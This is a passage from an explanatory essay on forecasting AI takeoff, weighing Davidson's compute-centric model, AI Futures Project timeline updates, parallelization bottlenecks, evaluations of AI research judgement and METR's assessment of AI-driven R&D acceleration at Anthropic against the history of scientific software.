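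## What does the record imply for forecasts of AI takeoff?

Forecasting takeoff requires estimating how much AI speeds up AI research as it improves. The history of chip design, crystallography, protein science and drug discovery mostly provides evidence about the gap between how much software speeds up single tasks and how much it speeds up a whole field.

### Davidson's compute-centric model

Tom Davidson's compute-centric model, drafted for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy in 2023, was an early attempt to include this gap in a forecast. An older forecast, Bio Anchors, estimated how much computing power it would take to train an AI that can do any cognitive task, then assumed that algorithms and chips would improve at steady rates until someone could afford the training. In Davidson's model, those rates depend on research effort, and AI supplies part of that effort long before it can do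 every cognitive task.

Davidson measured takeoff from when AI could readily do 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2022, to when it could do all of them. He guessed that training AI to do all of them would take 10,000 times as much "effective compute" (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) as training it to do 20%. Takeoff would then last 5.7 years if effective compute grew fivefold a year, or two years if it grew 100-fold a year. Davidson thought growth would probably be faster than fivefold and could reach 100-fold.

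Partial automation is one reason Davidson expected fast growth. He thought AI would already do 20% to 40% of the cognitive tasks in AI research by the start of takeoff, speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.3 to 1.8. Amdahl's law gives similar figures, 1.25 and 1.67, if the automated tasks take no time. The speed-up grows as AI takes over more tasks, and in Davidson's simulations this made takeoff about 2.5 times shorter. Assuming that AI able to do every cognitive task arrives this century, he gave a 50% chance that takeoff would last less than three years and a 25% chance that it would last less than one.

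Some of the inputs are out of date. Davidson doubted that 2023 AI could readily do even 1% of tasks, and thought AI that could do all of them was unlikely by 2030. He assumed that training AI to do all tasks would take around 10^36 operations with 2020 algorithms. With 10^31 instead, his estimate of the chance of a takeoff in under a year rose to about 40%.

The AI Futures Project's model, first published in December 2025, has a similar feedback loop and newer inputs. Its first milestone is the Automated Coder, an AI so useful that the leading company would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using AI for code. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, explain that they used to forecast this milestone from METR's measurements of how long a coding task AI can complete, but nobody knew what length would be enough for an Automated Coder. They now prefer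 to extrapolate how many times faster AI makes programmers at the leading companies, by estimating how long the excess of that number over 1 takes to double. If AI now makes programmers twice as fast and the excess doubles every six months, it will make them three times as fast in six months and five times as fast in a year.

An error in estimating a tool's effect shifts the date in this kind of forecast. If programmers say a tool makes them three times as fast but it actually makes them 1.5 times as fast, their gain over normal speed is 0.5 instead of 2. With the same six-month doubling time, the milestone arrives two doublings, or a year, later than forecast.

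### Is AI research a special case?

Nearly all AI research happens on computers. Nobody has to grow a crystal or recruit patients, so software could in principle take over every step. But experiments need computing power, and training a new model can take months.

In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Davidson and Daniel Eth argue that these limits may not stop AI progress from accelerating, even with a fixed stock of chips. They estimate that the computing needed to train or run a language model of a given ability has halved about every six months, while the number of researchers has grown more slowly. Once AI does the research, each halving lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. If human researchers achieved each halving with less than a doubling of their numbers, an AI workforce that doubles with each halving should achieve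 each one sooner than the last.

The chip industry also doubled its results with less than double the effort, since each doubling of transistor density took only about 14% more researchers than the one before. This didn't lead to runaway progress, because denser chips did not produce more chip researchers. Forethought's argument therefore depends on AI replacing researchers completely or almost completely. It also measures research effort only by the number of researchers, although computing power for experiments was also growing. If much of the progress came from the extra computing power, adding AI researchers without adding chips would achieve less than the estimate implies.

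Better algorithms could ease both of the physical limits. When they double efficiency, a company can train an equally good model in two months instead of four, or run twice as many experiments of the same size. But companies have used much of the gain to train larger models, which is why Whitfill and Wu found that large experiments had become more expensive. The limits matter less if companies can reliably predict from small experiments what will work in a large model.

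In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Epoch AI economist Trammell (2026) raises a different problem. Two research teams that do the same work make no more progress than one, so extra researchers help only if someone can divide the research into different useful parts. Many of those parts also have to wait for others. If an idea takes ten rounds of experiments, and each round lasts three days and depends on the one before, the work will take a month whether there are a thousand AI researchers or a million.

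New methods can raise the number of researchers who can usefully work at once. Trammell's example is Anthropic's software for coordinating teams of agents. If such methods improve as fast as the number of AI researchers grows, research accelerates as in the usual models. If the methods improve more slowly, research accelerates more slowly, and in the worst case it settles at a faster but steady rate. Trammell still thinks automating research will probably lead to a technological explosion, but that nobody can predict when without knowing how many researchers can usefully work at once. He suggests measuring this limit by giving larger and larger groups of agents the same problem for the same length of time and seeing when extra agents stop helping.

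A better researcher could also finish in fewer rounds. This would get around Trammell's limit without adding anyone to the team, so research judgement has become an important input to takeoff models.

### How good is AI's research judgement?

In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) measured one part of this judgement, the ability to choose experiments and draw conclusions from them. To separate it from programming skill, they had the model under test describe each experiment in words. A second AI, the same one in every run, wrote the code and reported the results. Each of the eight tasks, such as choosing training data for a small language model, allowed 40 hours on a single H100, an Nvidia AI chip. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, at least two per task, to work under the same rules, and compared 20 models with the best expert attempt at each task.

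The best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient with computing time as the best experts, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. At that rate, four or five rounds of experiments would do the work of ten. A run cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert. The leading models' efficiency doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled about every three months since.

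The quality of the final result has improved much more slowly, doubling about every 14.6 months over the whole period with no sign of acceleration. AI has become much quicker at reaching a good expert's result, but its lead over the expert at the end of the 40 hours is growing at the same pace as before.

The tasks were also easier to judge than most research, because every experiment got a quick and reliable score. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring on four tasks, the two models they tested became roughly half as efficient, though four tasks are too few to be sure of the drop. The models were worse than the experts at telling a real improvement from chance. Early on, the strongest experts checked how much results varied between identical runs, while one leading model rarely repeated an experiment.

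None of the 540 final submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a component new to the literature, nor did any of about 1,600 experiments from the models' most successful runs. The experts' submissions didn't either, so 40 hours on one chip may just be a poor setting for invention.

Another part of judgement is choosing which problem to work on. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) showed models 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research and asked which was better. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other human researchers. With only 92 pairs, 60% is hard to distinguish from the 50% that guessing would give. The test also measures only agreement with people's preferences, since nobody carried out the proposals to see which ones worked.

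Evidence about programmers' speed is harder to interpret. METR's randomised experiment in early 2025 found that AI slowed experienced programmers down by about 20%. By autumn 2026, Anthropic's staff informally estimated their gain from the company's internal models at about 12-fold. Both could be right, because the models improved greatly in between, but only the first figure comes from an experiment. In May, METR (2026) had criticised the sample size, coarse answer options and framing of an earlier Anthropic staff survey, and considered it weak evidence. The models' own abilities are also getting harder to measure, according to *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026).

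### How much faster is Anthropic's AI progress?

The closest thing to a measurement of how much AI research as a field has sped up is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which covers one company. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about 15 employees, and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing and staffing. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that Anthropic invited the review and that METR takes no payment for such work, though AI companies give it free use of their models.

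METR's main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as in the previous year and a half, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Estimates from other analyses ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models gave 1.4. METR concluded that progress on well-specified tasks is about twice as fast as before, but wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3.

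METR also guessed that AI causes about 80% of the current acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the change. Outsiders can't check the 80% figure because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

To double the rate of AI progress, the people who produce it must speed up by much more than a factor of two. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but wasn't involved in the assessment, calculates how much more in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). AI progress comes partly from better software and partly from more training compute. If software normally supplies 60% of progress and training compute keeps growing as before, software must improve about 2.7 times as fast to double the total, since 0.6 × 2.7 + 0.4 is about 2.

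Improving software takes both experiments and researchers' work. If the two matter equally, the elasticity of substitution between them (σ) is 1, and computing for experiments stays fixed, researchers' output has to rise by a factor of 2.7 squared, or about seven. Cotra's own range is four to nine. She raises the figure to about ten because faster progress uses up the easier ideas sooner. That is close to the 12-fold gain that Anthropic's staff report, but both numbers are too uncertain for the match to mean much.

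So AI research also has a large gap between how much people speed up and how much the field does. How much further the field can speed up depends heavily on σ. The table shows the pace of AI progress relative to its historical rate, under the same assumptions as before.

| Increase in researchers' output | Pace if σ = 0.5 | Pace if σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 12-fold | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| 100-fold | 1.6 | 6.4 |
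| Unlimited | 1.6 | no limit |

If σ is 0.5, roughly the median that Benjamin Jones uses for research in general, AI that only helped researchers could never raise the pace of research above 1.6 times its earlier rate. The AI Futures Project estimates from METR's report that AI has already raised the pace of AI research to 1.7 times its earlier rate (1 plus 80% of the extra 0.9). If that is right, bottlenecks are probably weaker in AI research than in most fields.

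Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, disputes the 80%. If AI makes researchers more productive, their employer has a strong incentive to buy more computing for their experiments, and the extra experiments also speed up progress. (METR's check concerned the computing used for training.) Allowing for this, Tadepalli puts AI's share of the acceleration below half, which would mean that AI sped up progress by a factor of less than 1.45. That is possible even with strong bottlenecks. But if the company bought the computing because AI had made it more useful, AI is still indirectly responsible for some of the gain.

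### The forecasts of November 2026

Five days after METR's report, the AI Futures Project shortened its forecasts. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) call the report their biggest single source of evidence. All of them now expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows development substantially. That milestone is roughly the point at which a company would rather have only AI researchers than a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

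The AI Futures Project's forecast dates had been moving for some time. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August Kokotajlo, the most bullish member of the group, still gave only even odds of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029.

| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, keeping only simulations that match a speed-up of 1.7 | February 2027 |
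| Extrapolating AI's research judgement | July or September 2027 |
| Extrapolating the research speed-up per point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| Extrapolating how much of Anthropic's research AI does | late 2027 |
| Extrapolating the speed-ups that staff report | mid-2028 |

The methods give fairly similar results, but they are far from independent. Most of them use data about Anthropic, and several rely on METR's estimate or on what staff say about themselves. None of the extrapolations can reveal a bottleneck that hasn't yet started to limit progress.

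The earliest date is the hardest to trust. In August even the group's most aggressive version of the model gave less than a 4% chance of a speed-up as large as 1.7 by November. When an observation is that unlikely under a model, either the observation or the model is wrong. Keeping only the few simulations that match the observation doesn't fix the model, and Lifland and colleagues say they couldn't reach strong conclusions about why it had failed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had also expected a smaller speed-up this year, of only 1.15 to 1.3.

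Jaffe and Sherburn show how sensitive the model is to research judgement. When they replaced its input for how fast that judgement improves with the trend from their own tests, the median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation, since it assumes that the trend continues, that it carries over to much larger experiments, and that skills they didn't test, such as choosing problems, improve just as fast.

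### Two ways to read the history

A sceptic can read the record of scientific software as a series of disappointments. Engineers simulated chips hundreds of times faster, chemists made 800 times as many compounds, and biologists got 200 million protein structures for free, but each field advanced far less than its tools did. The sceptic would therefore discount any forecast that infers a fast takeoff from a large gain on some tasks.

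One objection is that each of those tools covered only one step of research, so their small effects are weak evidence about a general system that can write the code, design the experiment, interpret the result and plan the next one.

Both sceptics and proponents of a fast takeoff can cite Amdahl's law, because a tool that covers a small share of the work hardly speeds up a project, while one that covers nearly all of it can speed it up greatly. The history of narrow scientific software is therefore good evidence that bottlenecks are real, but poor evidence about how much of the work AI will cover. Sceptics must also argue that AI will remain unable to do some important step.

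The two readings lead to different expectations for the next year or two. If the sceptic is right, researchers will report larger and larger gains while AI progress levels off at perhaps 1.5 to 2 times its old pace, and they will spend more time choosing problems and waiting for experiments. If progress depends on coverage, the pace itself should keep rising as each new model takes over more steps. Progress at more than three times the historical rate, without a matching jump in computing, would be very hard to explain on the sceptic's view.

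Current evidence favours the second reading for AI research, though not overwhelmingly. AI now matches or beats experts at choosing experiments on small, well-defined tasks, one of the steps that a few years ago seemed likely to stay human. Lorica notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. In mathematics, the field most like AI research in being almost entirely digital, progress on open problems jumped once general models could do most of the work of finding a proof.

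The sceptic's best evidence is the poor result on choosing between research proposals, because even a small share of research that AI doesn't cover could be decisive. Jaffe and Sherburn combined their trend with the economic model of Cunningham and colleagues, and found that improvements in algorithms could probably sustain themselves if AI directed all of the research. If a third of research spending still goes to people, the improvements sustain themselves only under favourable assumptions. They do not sustain themselves once experiments take more than about 30% of spending.

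In laboratory science, the evidence still favours the sceptic. General systems have made the digital steps faster there too, but AI-designed drugs have so far passed phase II trials at about the usual rate, and using AI to design a treatment doesn't make patients respond to it any sooner.

### Using the record in a forecast

A forecaster should first estimate the share of the work that AI covers, measured in time or money and including failed projects, and then how fast the slowest remaining step can go. Suppose AI does 90% of a company's research and people do the other 10%, which is deciding what to try. If each project still needs the same steps in the same proportions, even infinitely fast AI makes the research at most ten times as fast. If AI then does half of the deciding too, the limit rises to 20 times. At that stage, a forecaster would learn more from a better test of how well AI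 chooses problems than from another coding benchmark.

Speed-ups that users report are best treated as upper bounds on the speed-up of the field, unless there is evidence to the contrary. People tend to overestimate how much a tool helps them, and even an accurate report covers only their own part of the work. At Anthropic, the pace of progress roughly doubled when the reported gain was 12-fold, and some of that doubling had other causes.

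The rule has exceptions. A program that makes a new kind of result possible may save its users no time, as when a SAT solver ruled out 10^112 colourings. Good evidence of an exception would be that researchers finish results of the same difficulty sooner, or that a slow step disappears from projects altogether. An upper bound on the speed-up doesn't show that the true speed-up is small. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its mid-July models were low, but thought those models might already have crossed their early-warning threshold.

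Forecasts for AI research and for laboratory science should be separate. Davidson made a similar distinction in 2023, when he guessed that AI would take about three years to go from being able to do 20% of cognitive tasks to being able to do all of them, but about ten years to go from actually doing 20% to doing more than 95%. In cancer drug development, where trials alone take more than ten years, making all the earlier work instant would make the whole process only about 1.4 times as fast. Much better AI might eventually speed it up more by predicting which candidates will fail, so that companies waste fewer trials, but checking those predictions will still require running trials.
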